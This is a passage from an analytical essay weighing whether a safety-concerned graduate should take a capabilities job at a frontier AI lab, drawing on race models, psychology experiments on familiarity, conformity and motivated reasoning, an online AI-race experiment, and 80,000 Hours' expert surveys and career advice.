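These calculations all assume that people produce the progress, which is becoming less accurate. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May. In September, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February. The second figure is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervise the work.

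If Claude simply replaces human labour, the graduate contributes to the remaining 74 percent, and her 16 minutes a year fall to about 12. Using the figure for code would give a much larger reduction, but writing code is only one part of research, and a long piece of merged code may matter less than one decision about which experiment to run. AI could also make her more important. If the labs have plenty of agents and too few people who can direct and check them, a good engineer with a hundred agents may speed up progress more than a good engineer could before. That would raise k in the formula, unless AI does the same for safety researchers.

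Starting safety work early is worth more if there is little time left to do it. Eight years of safety work is a generous assumption if AI is about to take over most research. If she has only two years left after her two at the lab, the break-even chance rises from 2.5 to 10 percent, and with one year left it is 20 percent.

### Adding a team to a race

An extra company adds workers and also changes the existing companies' incentives. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this effect with several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's skill is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and each team chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its skill minus s, and the team with the highest score wins.

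The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care whose AI succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own.

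In the simplest case, no team knows how skilled any team is, including itself. Suppose all n teams choose the same safety level s, and one of them cuts its safety by a tiny amount. Its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and each extra win is worth s × e. But the cut also adds to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of races the team would have won anyway. The gain and loss balance at s = μ/(en), so the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero once μ is at least en. With μ and e both equal to 1, the risk is 50 percent for two teams, 67 percent for three and 80 percent for five.

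Adding teams also always increases the danger when every team knows every team's skill. The best team then only needs to stay ahead of the second-best, so it can take precautions in proportion to its lead. A large lead is less likely when there are more teams.

The exception is that more teams can reduce the risk when each team knows only its own skill. Weak teams then skimp on safety while strong ones take precautions, and a larger field makes a weak winner less likely. With e at 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 56 to 72 percent if μ is 1, but lowers it from 2.1 to 0.5 percent if μ is 6, where skill matters far more than cutting corners. Armstrong and colleagues still conclude that the most helpful way to change the number of teams is to encourage them to merge, whereas a person who founds a lab in order to stand nearby adds a team.

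### Adding a lab to a shared danger

Teams in the 2013 model run one race, and the same amount of caution slows each of them equally. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) models labs in the period between AI that can automate machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab puts 5 percent of its computing power into safety research and chooses how to split the rest between customers and capabilities research. More capabilities research gets a lab to the end of the period sooner. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what every lab stands to gain, and a lab that finishes early is more likely to win a commercial prize. In the baseline, a year's head start multiplies a lab's odds of winning the prize over a rival by 2.5.

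Each lab has to decide whether to finish a month later. An extra month lets safety researchers learn more before the systems become more dangerous, although it also means another month of exposure to the systems that exist. The net reduction in danger is what Gan calls the value of a month, measured in cumulative hazard, which is the monthly risk added up over the whole period. A lab accepts the delay only if this value is at least

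N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

where N is the number of labs, r the monthly rate at which they discount future gains, κ the importance of finishing early, and π the prize's share of everything the labs could gain. The first term grows with N because each lab counts only its own share of the danger it creates. The second grows because there are more rivals to take the prize from. If one rule made all the labs move together, speed would win nobody the prize, and they would accept a month's delay for a hazard reduction of just r. With three labs, the hurdle is 8.3 percent a month when they race and 0.25 percent under the common rule.

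Gan's second proposition is that this hurdle rises with each additional lab, so every lab does at least as much capabilities research as before. In the model, two labs put 11 percent of their computing power into capabilities research, three put in 50 percent, and four put in 95 percent, the maximum allowed. The probability of catastrophe is 53 percent with two labs, 75 percent with three, and 81 percent with four or five.

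The proposition assumes that if every lab keeps the same research share, a new lab leaves the total hazard unchanged and each lab is responsible for a smaller part of it. Gan also tries a version in which each lab adds a fixed amount of hazard. Labs may then do less research as their number grows, because the prize becomes a smaller part of the total gain and each lab's chance of winning it shrinks. Total risk still rises in every case calculated as the number of labs goes from one to five. In both versions, the new lab brings its own computing power. A start-up that takes chips from existing labs is a different case, but Gan cites work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which splitting a fixed pool of resources among more companies also shifts those resources towards speed.

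Nobody measured the model's inputs. The 75 percent risk for three labs and the 18 months they take come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan sets κ so that three labs choose the 50 percent research share. If the starting risk were 25 percent instead of 75, a common rule would lower it by 21 percentage points instead of 69. The direction of the result therefore deserves more weight than the percentages.

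The same figures give a rough estimate of the harm from the graduate's 16 minutes. If her work fell within this period and sped up all three labs equally, it would add about 0.003 percent to the cumulative hazard (0.00036 of a month at 8.3 percent a month). In this scenario the world has only a one in four chance of avoiding catastrophe, so the probability of catastrophe rises by about one in 130,000. If the catastrophe killed a billion people, her single year of work would add an expected 7,500 deaths. Someone who accepts the scenario can't call her contribution negligible just because it is a tiny share of AI progress. By the same calculation, a year of successful safety work would be enormously valuable.

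### Safety research that invites more risk

The break-even sum counts every hour of safety progress in full, but competition may cancel some of it. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) lets users explore a race in which a developer can have a more capable system only by accepting a higher risk of disaster. After a safety breakthrough, the developer can keep the same performance at lower risk or use the improvement to push performance further.

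Modeling Cooperation, the group that built the app with Trager, compares this to seat belts and bicycle helmets. People who feel safer take some extra risks, but usually not enough to lose the whole benefit. Companies in a race also have rivals to beat, and in the model they can take so much extra risk that the whole benefit disappears. A breakthrough could even leave the world in more danger than before, but only under restrictive assumptions, and the group considers it highly unlikely in practice.

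However, any safety improvement reduces the risk at a company that has already pushed performance as far as it can afford, because the company cannot turn the extra safety into speed. Very large improvements also help, because they bring companies up to that limit. Oddly, this means a small advance in safety does the most good at companies that never cared much about safety, since they were at the limit from the start.

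In Gan's model, labs race faster when safety research becomes more productive, but this cancels only 26 to 34 percent of the reduction in risk. A loss of 30 percent would raise the graduate's break-even chance from 2.5 to about 3.6 percent, a much smaller change than a different value of w could make. In the worst case of the Trager model, though, the safety career she hopes to move to would do nothing to make up for the first two years. In such a race, Critch's exemption for technical safety researchers would depend on companies not using every improvement to go faster.

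### A careful entrant

People who start a lab for safety reasons expect it to behave differently from other labs. They hope it will lead the field and use the lead carefully, or get its rivals to cooperate. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same aims and range of skill, so their results don't test this hope. But their model is simple enough to extend.

With two teams, μ and e equal to 1, and nobody's skill known, the risk is 50 percent. If a third team joins that always takes complete precautions, and the other two know it, solving for the new equilibrium gives a risk of 49.9 percent, compared with 67 percent if the third team were ordinary. The careful team doesn't raise the risk, but it barely lowers it because it wins only about 4 percent of races.

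If the careful team's head start in skill equals the whole gap between the weakest and strongest possible rivals, it wins 60 percent of races and the risk of disaster falls to 29 percent. The risk falls even though its rivals respond by cutting their safety from 0.50 to 0.27, a response consistent with the title of a laboratory study, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026). In this extension, the careful lab therefore needs a big lead and has to gain it without giving up the precautions it exists to take.

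It is also not obvious that outsiders should help the careful lab compete. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that, under many assumptions, it is better to subsidise computing power for the developer that cares less about safety. The careful developer needs the help less because it won't compromise as much on safety to keep up. The result covers developers that value safety only because a disaster would cost them their returns, which may not describe a lab with idealistic founders. But a talented engineer helps a lab much as a subsidy does, and the careful lab she joins to help win may have stayed careful without her. Rewarding safe conduct looks more promising. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, find that rewarding those who follow safety measures can, in several scenarios, speed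 up development while keeping it safe.

A new lab might also help by encouraging cooperation, even if it doesn't win. In the 2013 model, when nobody knows anyone's skill, two teams with maximum enmity (e = 1) run a 50 percent risk, but three teams with half as much enmity run a 33 percent risk. A newcomer could therefore reduce the danger if it made every lab trust the others more. It would have to improve relations between its rivals too, which is a lot to expect from a company competing with them for staff and customers.

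Whether labs can sustain cooperation depends partly on how dangerous they think the technology is. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms whose progress becomes dangerous when it exceeds a steadily rising level of safety. The only equilibrium is a race when the danger is low and holding back when it is high. At intermediate levels of danger, both are equilibria, and a lab's reputation might determine which one occurs, because each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Holding back is harder to sustain if firms can hide their latest capabilities.

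This seems to conflict with *Racing to the precipice*, where teams are safest when they know nothing about each other. The results probably differ because those teams race only once and can use information only to decide how much safety to give up, while firms that watch each other for years can use it to check that a rival is still holding back.

An ordinary employee could also help with cooperation. One expert in 80,000 Hours' collection thinks the outcome depends mainly on whether the first two to five major labs can deal with each other in good faith, agree on norms, and stop many smaller labs from forming. For this expert, capabilities work at a major lab is justified if the person can honestly convince the lab that a rival is 1 percent less likely to betray it than the lab had thought. An effect of 0.1 percent might be too small, and 10 percent would be more than enough. This gives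 people who stand nearby a definite target, though a junior engineer on a pretraining team would struggle to get near 1 percent. The expert also says that people who can't judge whether they are improving relations between labs should probably stay out of capabilities research.

Founders of careful labs often argue that others will build the technology anyway. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, examine the same reasoning when countries use it. In the version they criticise, two countries each get 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does. They reply that racing carries catastrophic risks for the winner too, that coming first may not bring lasting dominance, and that a country's own choice affects whether its opponent races. They accept that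 racing may be warranted against an opponent that is certain to race, but they find such certainty implausible. A new lab can likewise make its founders' prediction come true if rivals speed up because it exists.

Replaceability applies to companies too, and it may determine whether a careful new lab does good or harm. Gan calculates that if one of three labs almost stops its capabilities research, the other two reduce the share of their computing power used for such research from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk is 57 percent. The risk would have been 75 percent if investors had instead funded a third lab that raced like the others, and 53 percent if there had been only two labs, so the careful lab lowers the risk in the first case and slightly raises it in the second. (The comparison with two labs is rough, because the model assigns each lab a smaller part of the total hazard when there are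 three.) If the careful lab keeps 10 percent of its computing power for capabilities research to stay in the race, the risk is 68 percent, so its founders would need to be fairly sure that a worse lab would otherwise take its place.

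## Experiments on familiarity, conformity and racing

In the race models, nobody's aims or beliefs change, but Critch's argument depends on the job changing the person who takes it. On this account, the researcher gets used to the technology, persuades herself that her work helps with safety, and hears her colleagues say the same. Psychologists have tested each of these tendencies separately, mostly on students and paid online participants.

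### Liking what is familiar

Critch names only one psychological finding, the mere-exposure effect. *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure* (Zajonc, 1968) introduces it with a news story about a student who attended a class at Oregon State University inside a big black bag. According to the professor, the other students were hostile at first, then curious, and finally friendly.

In his first experiment, Zajonc showed 72 people invented seven-letter words on cards, for about two seconds each, and had them repeat each word aloud. Every participant saw two of the words 25 times, two ten times, and others five times, twice or once. Zajonc then said the words were Turkish adjectives and asked participants to rate from 0 to 6 how good they guessed each word's meaning was, including two words they hadn't seen before. He varied which words each group saw often, so that the result couldn't come just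 from some words sounding more pleasant. Each of the 12 words got better ratings from people who had seen it at least five times than from people who had seen it no more than twice.

The effect also appeared when people only looked at the items. Repetition raised the ratings of 11 of 12 Chinese-like characters and 9 of 12 yearbook photographs of men. For the photographs, participants rated how much they might like the person.

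Across 208 experiments from the two decades after Zajonc's paper, the average correlation between exposure and liking was 0.26, which means exposure accounts for about 7 percent of the variation in liking (0.26 squared). Some experiments find no effect. In *When Challenging Art Gets Liked*, for example, 24 participants in Vienna liked portraits no better after repeated exposure.

Liking rises with repeated exposure and then falls, according to *A re-examination of the mere exposure effect* (Montoya, Horton and colleagues, 2017), which combined 268 curves from 81 articles. The background review in *Headlines win elections* says the effect is reliable at about ten presentations and can reverse for some kinds of material at 30 or more.

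This matters for the graduate with the pretraining offer, who would pass 30 encounters with her lab's model within days. She and the outsiders she might reassure have probably also used chatbots for years. Zajonc found that liking grows with the logarithm of exposure, so ten more encounters add very little for someone who has already had a thousand. Mere exposure may have made the whole public a little fonder of AI, but it doesn't explain well why people inside a lab would become more relaxed than people outside it.

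### From liking to feeling safe

People can like something and still think it dangerous, as motorcyclists do. Critch's argument depends on familiarity making people feel safer, and Zajonc's explanation of his results suggests how it might. He proposed that anything new arouses some fear, which fades if nothing bad follows. To test this, he measured skin conductance, a sign of arousal, in 15 people as they looked at the invented words (one person's data was lost to a machine fault). The responses shrank with repetition and levelled off after seven or eight showings.

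*Exposure Effects and Associative Learning* (Zajonc, Markus and Wilson, 1974) found that people warmed even to things they had disliked at first, unless something unpleasant accompanied every exposure. Being worried may not prevent this. *Stimulus Threat and Exposure Context Modulate the Effect of Mere Exposure* reviews earlier evidence that exposure can improve attitudes towards things that seem threatening. It also cites evidence that the effect is stronger in anxious people, but notes a conflicting result on the role of anxiety.

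If Zajonc's explanation is right, familiarity would mislead people most about rare disasters. An engineer could work on AI models for years without seeing a catastrophe, and each uneventful day would reduce her unease. She would have some evidence about the safety of those models, but much less about a more capable one that nobody has built yet.

The direct evidence on perceived risk is weaker than the evidence on liking. In *If It's Difficult to Pronounce, It Must Be Risky*, Song and Schwarz (2009) point out that people rate familiar technologies as less risky, but may do so because they know more about them. To separate familiarity from knowledge, they invented food additives that nobody could know anything about. Easily pronounced names such as Magnalroxate feel more familiar than names such as Hnegripitrom. On a scale from 1 (very safe) to 7 (very harmful), 20 students gave the difficult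 names an average of 4.12 and the easy ones 3.70. Another 15 students gave them 4.76 and 3.68, and also rated the difficult names as newer, which explained part of the difference. In a third experiment, 35 students expected amusement-park rides with difficult names to be both more sickening and more exciting. If familiar names only created a pleasant feeling, they should have made the rides sound less sickening but more exciting, so this result suggests that they do more than that.

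*If It's Difficult to Pronounce, It Might Not Be Risky* tested new sets of names and could not reproduce the effect, except in a final study where the difficult names also differed in length. The original finding may have depended on the particular names that Song and Schwarz chose.

Surveys from dangerous workplaces fit Critch's worry better, but they are not experiments. *Pilot Study on Risk Perception in Practices with Medical Cyclotrons* surveyed Latin American centres that make radioactive drugs and found that staff used to the routine tended to underestimate the risks. Its statistics imply about 46 respondents. *Korean Consumers’ Recognition of Risks Depending on the Provision of Safety Information* cites a similar pattern among disaster rescue squads. But experienced workers may be calmer because they have learned that a hazard is smaller than it looks, or because frightened colleagues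 have left. Older research comparing hazards averaged people's answers, as *Are Non-Native Plants Perceived to Be More Risky?* explains, so it can show that unfamiliar hazards seem riskier but not why one person worries more than another.

None of this tests the social half of Critch's claim, that people relax because somebody concerned is present. Experiments on the bystander effect come closer. In *Bystander intervention in emergencies* (1968), John Darley and Bibb Latané let students overhear what sounded like another student having a seizure. Before it ended, 85 percent of those who believed nobody else could hear went for help, compared with 31 percent of those who believed four others were listening. In *The bystander-effect* (2011), Peter Fischer and colleagues combined later experiments and found the effect weaker in dangerous emergencies. A student or donor who leaves AI safety to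 the worried people already at the labs might be making the same mistake, though they have years rather than minutes to find out what those people do.

### Going along with colleagues

Value drift could happen through conformity, if the graduate's beliefs moved towards her colleagues'. In the best-known conformity experiments, which Solomon Asch reported in *Studies of independence and conformity* (1956), 123 students judged which of three lines matched a fourth. Each sat in a group of actors who all gave the same wrong answer in 12 of the 18 rounds. The students gave the group's wrong answer 37 percent of the time in those rounds, though about a quarter of them never did. People who judged alone made mistakes less than 1 percent of the time.

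In *The power of social influence* (2023), Axel Franzen and Sebastian Mader replicated the finding with 210 people in Switzerland and got an error rate of 33 percent. Paying for correct answers reduced it to 25 percent. When they asked about political opinions instead, people went along with the group 38 percent of the time. Opinions about AI risk are more like political opinions than like judgments of line length, since nobody can settle them by looking.

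People can give an answer aloud without believing it. The graduate might keep quiet about her worries in meetings and still act on them when she chooses her next job. Value drift requires her private beliefs to change, and we can learn little about that from experiments that put people with strangers for a few minutes.

Another of Asch's results supports the case for working at a lab. When one other person in the room gave the correct answer, participants made only about a quarter as many conforming errors. An engineer who says in a planning meeting that a model needs more testing could therefore make it much easier for a colleague with the same doubt to agree. She doesn't need seniority for this, but she does have to speak, because if all the concerned employees stay quiet, each of them faces what looks like a unanimous group.

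### Believing what suits the job

Critch worries about a kind of rationalisation that psychologists study as motivated reasoning, in which people judge evidence partly by whether they like the conclusion it supports. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues, 1995), 94 pairs of students read the file of a real lawsuit about a motorcycle accident. One student in each pair played the injured plaintiff and the other played the defendant. Each guessed how much the judge had awarded, with a small bonus for accuracy, and then the pair tried to agree on a settlement.

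Half the pairs learned their roles before reading the file. The plaintiffs in this group guessed about $18,600 more than the defendants, and 28 percent of the pairs failed to settle. The other pairs read the file first and then learned their roles. Their guesses differed by about $6,900, and only 6 percent failed to settle. The students had only just been given their sides, but this still affected how they read the evidence.

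The bias also appears outside the laboratory. Peter Schwardmann, Egon Tripodi and Joël van der Weele (2022), in *Self-Persuasion*, studied international debating competitions, where organisers assign sides at random. Debaters shifted their factual beliefs towards the side they had to argue. The shift was smaller than in laboratory studies, but neither an hour of hearing both sides nor a tenfold increase in the reward for accuracy removed it.

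This finding is the best experimental support for Critch's account of the individual. An engineer whose salary, friendships and self-respect depend on her work being good for the world has more at stake than a debater. The finding also applies to people who work on safety and to critics who have built careers on opposing the labs.

Babcock and her colleagues then looked for remedies. Telling students about the bias had no effect on their guesses or their chance of settling. When students were asked to list the weaknesses in their own case, 4 percent of pairs failed to settle, compared with 35 percent of pairs who had made no list, though the experiment used only 49 pairs. Knowing about Critch's warning therefore probably won't protect the graduate, but she could copy the experiment by writing down how dangerous she thinks the work is before she accepts the offer, and then listing the best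 reasons to think that her presence will achieve nothing.

### Feeling licensed by good intentions

Moral licensing is the idea that a good act, or a reminder of being a good person, makes people feel freer to behave badly afterwards. It could affect someone who feels that worrying about AI, or once raising a concern, has earned her the right to build it. In a much-cited experiment by Sonya Sachdeva and colleagues, *Sinning saints and saintly sinners* (2009), 46 students wrote a short story about themselves using flattering, unflattering or neutral words, and could then donate to charity. The students who used flattering words gave $1.07 on average, those who used neutral words $2.71, and those who used unflattering words $5.30.

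Irene Blanken and colleagues tried to reproduce that paper's findings in *Three attempts to replicate the moral licensing effect* (2014), with 105, 150 and 940 participants, and failed each time. A year later, they combined 91 studies of licensing with 7,397 participants and found an average effect of 0.31 standard deviations, which is small to moderate. Published studies showed larger effects than unpublished ones. Niclas Kuper and Antonia Bott corrected for this bias in two ways in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?* (2019). One method gave an effect of 0.18 and the other gave almost exactly zero. Critch's argument doesn't need moral licensing, and the evidence for licensing is too weak to add much to it.

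### An AI race for two players

The race models predict that competition will make developers take less care. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, pairs of online volunteers played out such a race for money. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited 471 people and analysed the choices of 338. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a comprehension test.

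Each player ran a company and chose Safe or Unsafe development in every round, then saw the other player's choice. Safe moved the company forward one step, and Unsafe moved it one and a half. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 unit of experimental money, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe player 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds. From the fifth onwards, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, which gives an average of nine rounds. The player who was further ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

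A winner who had chosen Unsafe in every round faced a 10, 60 or 90 percent risk, depending on the group, of a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. Choosing Unsafe in only half the rounds halved that risk. Losers faced no such risk.

Under these rules, two players who always chose Safe would each earn 59 units over nine rounds in any of the three groups. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect slightly more, about 61 units each, if the maximum risk was 10 percent, but only 27 at 60 percent and 7 at 90 percent.

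The researchers registered two predictions in advance, and the data supported neither. They expected less unsafe play at 90 percent than at 60 percent, but people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time in both groups. They also expected people's attitudes to risk to predict their choices. They measured these attitudes by asking each player to pick one of six gambles, and found no such relationship.

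The 10 percent group, which the researchers added later, chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time. This difference was barely statistically significant in a direct comparison, and it was not significant in the main analysis, which controlled for players' backgrounds and earlier moves. The comparison is also weaker because the researchers recruited the groups at different times, and 69 percent of the lowest-risk group came from South Africa, compared with 23 percent of the 60 percent group.

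The title comes from exploratory analyses that the researchers did after their predictions failed. Among pairs who had both chosen Safe in the previous round, a player who was one step further behind had about 34 percent higher odds of choosing Unsafe, which would raise a 50 percent chance to about 57 percent. The result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in two others (p = 0.113 and 0.064).

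The effect of position also depended on what the players had just done. After a round in which both had chosen Unsafe, the same estimates imply that the player who was ahead was slightly more likely to choose it again. A simpler analysis that ignored these differences found no clear effect of position, though its estimate leaned towards more unsafe play by the leader. The claim that falling behind drives unsafe development is therefore much stronger than the data support.

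The rival's last move was a better predictor. In the main analysis, which included both players' previous moves without interactions, the odds of choosing Unsafe were more than twice as high after the rival had chosen it. But when the researchers allowed for differences in how reckless pairs were overall, in the analysis they had planned in advance, the association was smaller and just short of significance (p = 0.057). They also warn that these associations don't isolate the effect of one move on the next.

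### A careful person in the trailing company

Suppose a cautious engineer joins a developer that is behind its rivals, hoping to make it more careful. The null result on risk attitudes counts against her plan. The estimates are compatible with the boldest gamblers having at most about 20 percent higher odds of choosing Unsafe than the most cautious players, and they lean slightly in the opposite direction. The players had complete control of their companies, so an engineer who shares control with hundreds of colleagues should expect her caution to matter less.

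However, one choice among six gambles is a crude measure, and disliking a risk to one's own bonus is different from fearing a catastrophe for everyone, which the game didn't include. Only the winner could suffer a setback, so a trailing player who took risks had less to lose than the leader. A real lab could cause a disaster that harmed its own staff and everyone else even while it was trailing. People who care about that have a reason for restraint that the game didn't give any player.

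The game also suggests a more hopeful possibility, that a careful person might do more good by showing the rival that her company is careful than by restraining her own company in private. At a maximum risk of 60 percent, both players always choosing Unsafe is an equilibrium, at least among the few simple strategies that the researchers compared, even though it earns them less than half of what mutual safety would. At 90 percent, the only equilibrium is to start with Safe and then copy the other player. However, players saw each other's choices after every round, whereas labs often cannot see what precautions their rivals take, and an ordinary engineer has little authority to tell rivals about her own lab's precautions.

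### Minutes in a laboratory, years in a job

The race was part of a session of about 20 minutes, and participants could earn at most £5 in bonuses. Higher stakes could change people's behaviour in either direction. Money reduced conformity in the Swiss experiment because it rewarded correct answers, but even a larger reward did not shift the debaters' beliefs. A lab pays its engineers for helping it succeed and gives them no comparable reward for judging the danger correctly.

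Value drift is supposed to take years, and none of these experiments followed lab employees for that long. They also assigned people to groups or roles, whereas engineers choose their employers and can leave. If a team is unanimous after five years, its members may have changed their minds, or those who disagreed may have left. If the dissenters left with their beliefs intact, the graduate could take the job for two years and expect to keep hers.

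To test whether capabilities jobs change people's estimates of AI risk, researchers could survey applicants before hiring decisions and every year afterward, including those who later quit. They would compare people who narrowly got an offer with people who narrowly missed one. The two groups would start out fairly similar, so if their estimates diverged, the job would be a likely cause.

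## Surveys of experts, interviews with staff and career records

Nobody has published a study that follows applicants for capabilities jobs through several years of employment. The available evidence comes from surveys of experts who know the labs, interviews with technology workers who had ethical concerns, and the career records of people who trained in safety research. These sources all miss some of the people who matter most, such as engineers who joined a lab worried about AI risk, stopped worrying, and no longer answer surveys about it.

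### Eleven experts on capabilities jobs

For *Anonymous advice*, 80,000 Hours asked 22 people whether someone who wants to reduce AI risk should be open to roles that advance capabilities. It chose the people it thought were best informed, and eleven replied. The collection is undated but was public by May 2023. One expert seems to refer to GPT-4 as unreleased, which would date that reply to before March 2023.

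Only some of the experts mention junior staff, so sorting them takes some judgment.

| Position on a capabilities job | Expert | Main reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Favours it for learning | 1 | A junior person's new skills probably do more good than her work does harm |
| | 4 | Only with precautions against value drift, and not to lobby from a junior post |
| Sees a net benefit under conditions | 8 | There must be good reasons to go besides the capabilities work |
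| | 10 | She should speak up and stay able to leave |
| | 11 | She must improve trust between the major labs |
| Judges the particular project | 2 | Supports safety research that is closely tied to capabilities |
| | 6 | Avoids the main bottlenecks to general AI, even if the job teaches a lot |
| | 7 | Sceptical unless there is a big payoff of another kind |
| Opposed | 3 | The harm of faster progress swamps any influence or insight |
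| | 5 | No pushing the frontier and no publishing of advances |
| | 9 | Any slowdown helps, and talented people should work on safety |

Expert 1 gives the most encouraging advice to beginners, but expects working at a lab to change their views. In this expert's experience, people at labs tend to have or develop the view that alignment will be fairly easy, probably in large part through motivated reasoning and conformity. The expert would be most excited by an alignment researcher who spends some years at labs and some elsewhere. The expert doesn't encourage beginners to take fundraising or publicity jobs, because these speed up a lab a great deal and teach little that a safety project could use.

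Expert 4 favours a capabilities role for learning if the person keeps friends who worry about AI risk and keeps reading new work on it, and opposes it otherwise. Expert 4 also points out that faster AI progress leaves concerned people less time to reach influential positions. This counts against taking a junior capabilities job as the first step towards a senior one, since the work shortens the time available to get there.

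Among those who see a net benefit, Expert 8 expects safety to draw on fields that now look like capabilities research, including security, robustness and systems that keep learning after training, and so wants people concerned about safety to spread out across machine learning. Expert 10 thinks one engineer's effect on progress is usually small and could be outweighed by benefits such as helping a lab do better safety research. But Expert 10 also says the engineer should avoid any financial or psychological situation that would make it too hard to switch to a job more focused on doing good.

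Expert 11 adds the strange condition that an employee with an insight that would bring general AI six months closer should probably not tell her employer. An engineer on a pretraining team would then be withholding the most valuable thing the lab hired her to find. Few people could do that for years and remain the trusted colleague who improves relations between companies.

Expert 6 asks more questions about the work itself, such as whether it encourages others to spend more on AI, whether it makes new alignment research possible, and who will see the results. The expert concludes that people should avoid work on the bottlenecks to general AI unless it has a clear benefit for alignment or careful safeguards, "even if there is a learning or career upside". The expert thinks students needn't worry, because the vast majority of student projects don't matter much. Expert 2 says only that some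 safety approaches that overlap with capabilities are worth pursuing, such as amplification, which uses AI systems to extend what a human overseer can judge.

The three opponents object for different reasons. Expert 3 thinks concerned people could have a good influence on the culture by refusing capabilities work in large numbers, and that each one who accepts weakens the refusal. A junior researcher would therefore do more by refusing the job than by taking it. Expert 3 makes an exception for a team that works strictly in private, understands the danger, and can hold back an unsafe system. Expert 5 cares most about secrecy, and would accept a job at an AI company that doesn't push the frontier, publish its advances or attract new entrants. Expert 5 also warns against "paper-thin excuses about far-flung dreams of alignment relevance", which is close to Critch's complaint about rationalisation.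 Expert 9 argues that a talented person who chooses safety over capabilities both slows capabilities research and speeds up safety research. Expert 9 also advises looking at the team as well as the company, since labs with a bad reputation can have good safety teams, and labs that talk a lot about safety can have large capabilities teams.

Experts 1, 4, 8 and 10 would probably let the graduate accept her pretraining offer in order to learn, and Experts 3, 5, 6 and 9 would probably tell her to refuse. Expert 7 leans against accepting, Expert 2 gives no answer, and a junior engineer would struggle to meet Expert 11's condition. None of them recommends a junior job simply because it puts a worried person in the building. Expert 8 comes closest, seeing significant benefits in having people who understand the risk "prominent throughout" AI organisations, though a new engineer wouldn't be one of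 those prominent people.

80,000 Hours picked people it knew to hold a range of views, and half of them didn't answer, so this even split doesn't show that informed opinion is evenly split. It claims only that the replies are likely to represent the range of views in the wider group, not how many people hold each one. The experts also don't report what happened to junior people who followed their advice. Anonymity lets them criticise labs freely, but it also means readers can't tell which of them work for a lab.

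### What 80,000 Hours has recommended since 2023

80,000 Hours used the replies in its June 2023 career review. It listed the "possibility of shaping the lab's approach to governance, security, and standards" as one advantage of lab jobs. It considered advancing capabilities probably harmful overall, but wrote that many capabilities roles, especially junior ones, would not be harmful and could be beneficial.

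In the same review, 80,000 Hours advised readers not to take certain positions unless they felt "awesome" about the lab as a force for good. The first example was work that makes training very large models more efficient. The 2023 advice would therefore have counted the graduate's actual task against her, even though it treated her low seniority as a point in her favour. 80,000 Hours also told readers that they probably wouldn't affect many specific decisions unless they were, or could become, very senior.

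In May 2024, 80,000 Hours decided to revise the review because events of the previous year had made it more concerned about frontier companies, including the OpenAI board's failed attempt to remove chief executive Sam Altman and the departure of several senior safety staff. The new version, published that August, no longer lists shaping a lab's approach as an advantage and omits the reassurance about junior capabilities roles. 80,000 Hours now says that wanting to influence a company's culture or decisions "probably shouldn't be a big reason" to take a role there, though it can be a bonus for someone who expects to do good in other ways. It also says that internal complaints, whistleblowing and resignation probably make no difference in many cases and can backfire.

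The default advice is also stronger in the revised review. 80,000 Hours thinks the overwhelming majority of roles at these companies speed up progress towards transformative AI, and it recommends avoiding them unless the applicant trusts the company's leadership and structures. It thinks scaling large models is likely to speed up progress most. The graduate's job is on a scaling team, so she would need a very good opinion of that lab's leaders.

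In its revised advice, 80,000 Hours still considers frontier companies among the best places to gain career capital for AI safety, but it adds more qualifications. It warns that governments and independent evaluators may distrust someone with a financial stake in a lab, and that pay that rises with length of service keeps some people from leaving when they think they should. It is also wary of the argument for doing slightly harmful work now to do more good later, because people can use it to justify unethical actions. It doesn't rule the argument out, but recommends first trying hard to find the skills elsewhere.

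The 2023 review drew on two expert surveys and the 2024 revision on three. Only the first survey is public in full. 80,000 Hours doesn't report how many people answered the other two or what they said, so outsiders can't tell how much of the change in its advice reflects a change in expert opinion.

In September 2026, 80,000 Hours' review still used its 2024 text, with a few additions about OpenAI. It described the leading companies "as of summer 2024", although the field has changed greatly since then. The organisation's more recent advice appears elsewhere and is mostly about urgency. In *Why we’re increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026), the manager of the job board explains that it has stopped listing senior and mid-career jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change because transformative AI could quite plausibly arrive within five years. The board still lists junior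 jobs in those areas, in the hope that people will learn skills, such as estimating probabilities carefully, that they can later use in work on AI.

If the five-year estimate is right, two years of preparation at a lab would use up two-fifths of the time left. 80,000 Hours still thinks preparation is worthwhile for people at the start of their careers, and suggests some of them get it at charities. A charity job won't teach the graduate to run large training jobs, but it could teach her some of what she would need for policy or operations work without speeding up AI capabilities.

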